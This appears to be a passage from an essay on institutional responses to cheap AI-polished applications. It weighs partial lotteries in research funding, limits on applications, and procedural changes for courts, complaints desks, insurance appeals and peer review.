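In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund and the funder draws the winners at random from those. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* lists several funders that do this, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has been trialling a partial lottery for its small research grants since 2022 and extended the trial to another scheme in 2024.

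A lottery reduces the value of polish, because a proposal that has passed the threshold gains nothing from being better written. It may not lower the quality of funded proposals much if reviewers can't tell the best ones apart. In the earlier signalling example, once applicants had AI, a funder that picked at random from polished proposals did only slightly better than one that picked at random from all proposals. Real reviewers learn much more from a proposal than whether it is polished, so a lottery among all applicants would lower quality more than it did in the example, which is why funders keep the threshold.

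Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that after four rounds of the British Academy's lottery, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying for and winning its grants. The Academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants were more accepting of the result. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* describes an analysis of earlier rounds, which found that random allocation would have made no difference to the awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. The change may therefore have come mostly from who chose to apply rather than from the draw itself. Independent researchers are analysing the results.

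A lottery can fund a weak proposal over a much stronger one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this objection precise with the rule that a funder shouldn't reject a proposal while funding one that is clearly worse. A simple lottery among proposals above a threshold can break that rule. A funder can avoid most such cases by funding the clear winners outright and drawing lots only among proposals near the cutoff.

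A lottery can also make the volume problem worse. Suppose 40% of the proposals above the threshold win. A researcher who submits one acceptable proposal has a 40% chance of winning, and one who submits two has a chance of about 1 − 0.6² = 64%. AI makes the second proposal easy to write, so a lottery needs a strict limit on applications. A lottery also saves little reading if experts must assess every proposal first. Drawing lots before the review saves more. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study of one German funding line, in which drawing lots first was associated with more women and a lower estimated cost. However, it also means that some excellent proposals are never read, which is easier to accept for a £10,000 grant than for a five-year research programme.

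### Which change suits which venue?

| Venue | Changes that fit best | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company complaints desks | Short forms and audits | Forms are common, but nobody has tested their effect on polish; audits are a proposal |
| Insurance appeals | A list of missing documents in each refusal | Proposal |
| Courts and tribunals | Active judges, legal help, and deposits or filing bans in individual cases | In use; experiments support legal help |
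| Grant funders | Application limits with a lottery near the cutoff | In use, without a controlled comparison |
| Peer review | Length limits, and live questions about borderline papers | Length limits are in use; live questions are a proposal |

The stakes explain much of the difference between the venues. A bank can't hold a hearing over a $70 dispute, but it can ask for a date and a statement. A court that may be about to let a landlord evict someone can justify spending an hour on questions. Funders and conferences have to reject most applicants, who can usually try again. They can therefore use limits and even lotteries in ways that would be unfair to someone claiming money they are owed.

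Insurance appeals need a different change, because so many patients never appeal, even though a missing document may be the only reason they were refused treatment. An insurer could state in the refusal letter exactly which record or test result would change its decision. That would cost little and help people who don't use a chatbot as much as those who do. But insurers keep the money when patients give up, so a regulator would probably have to require it.
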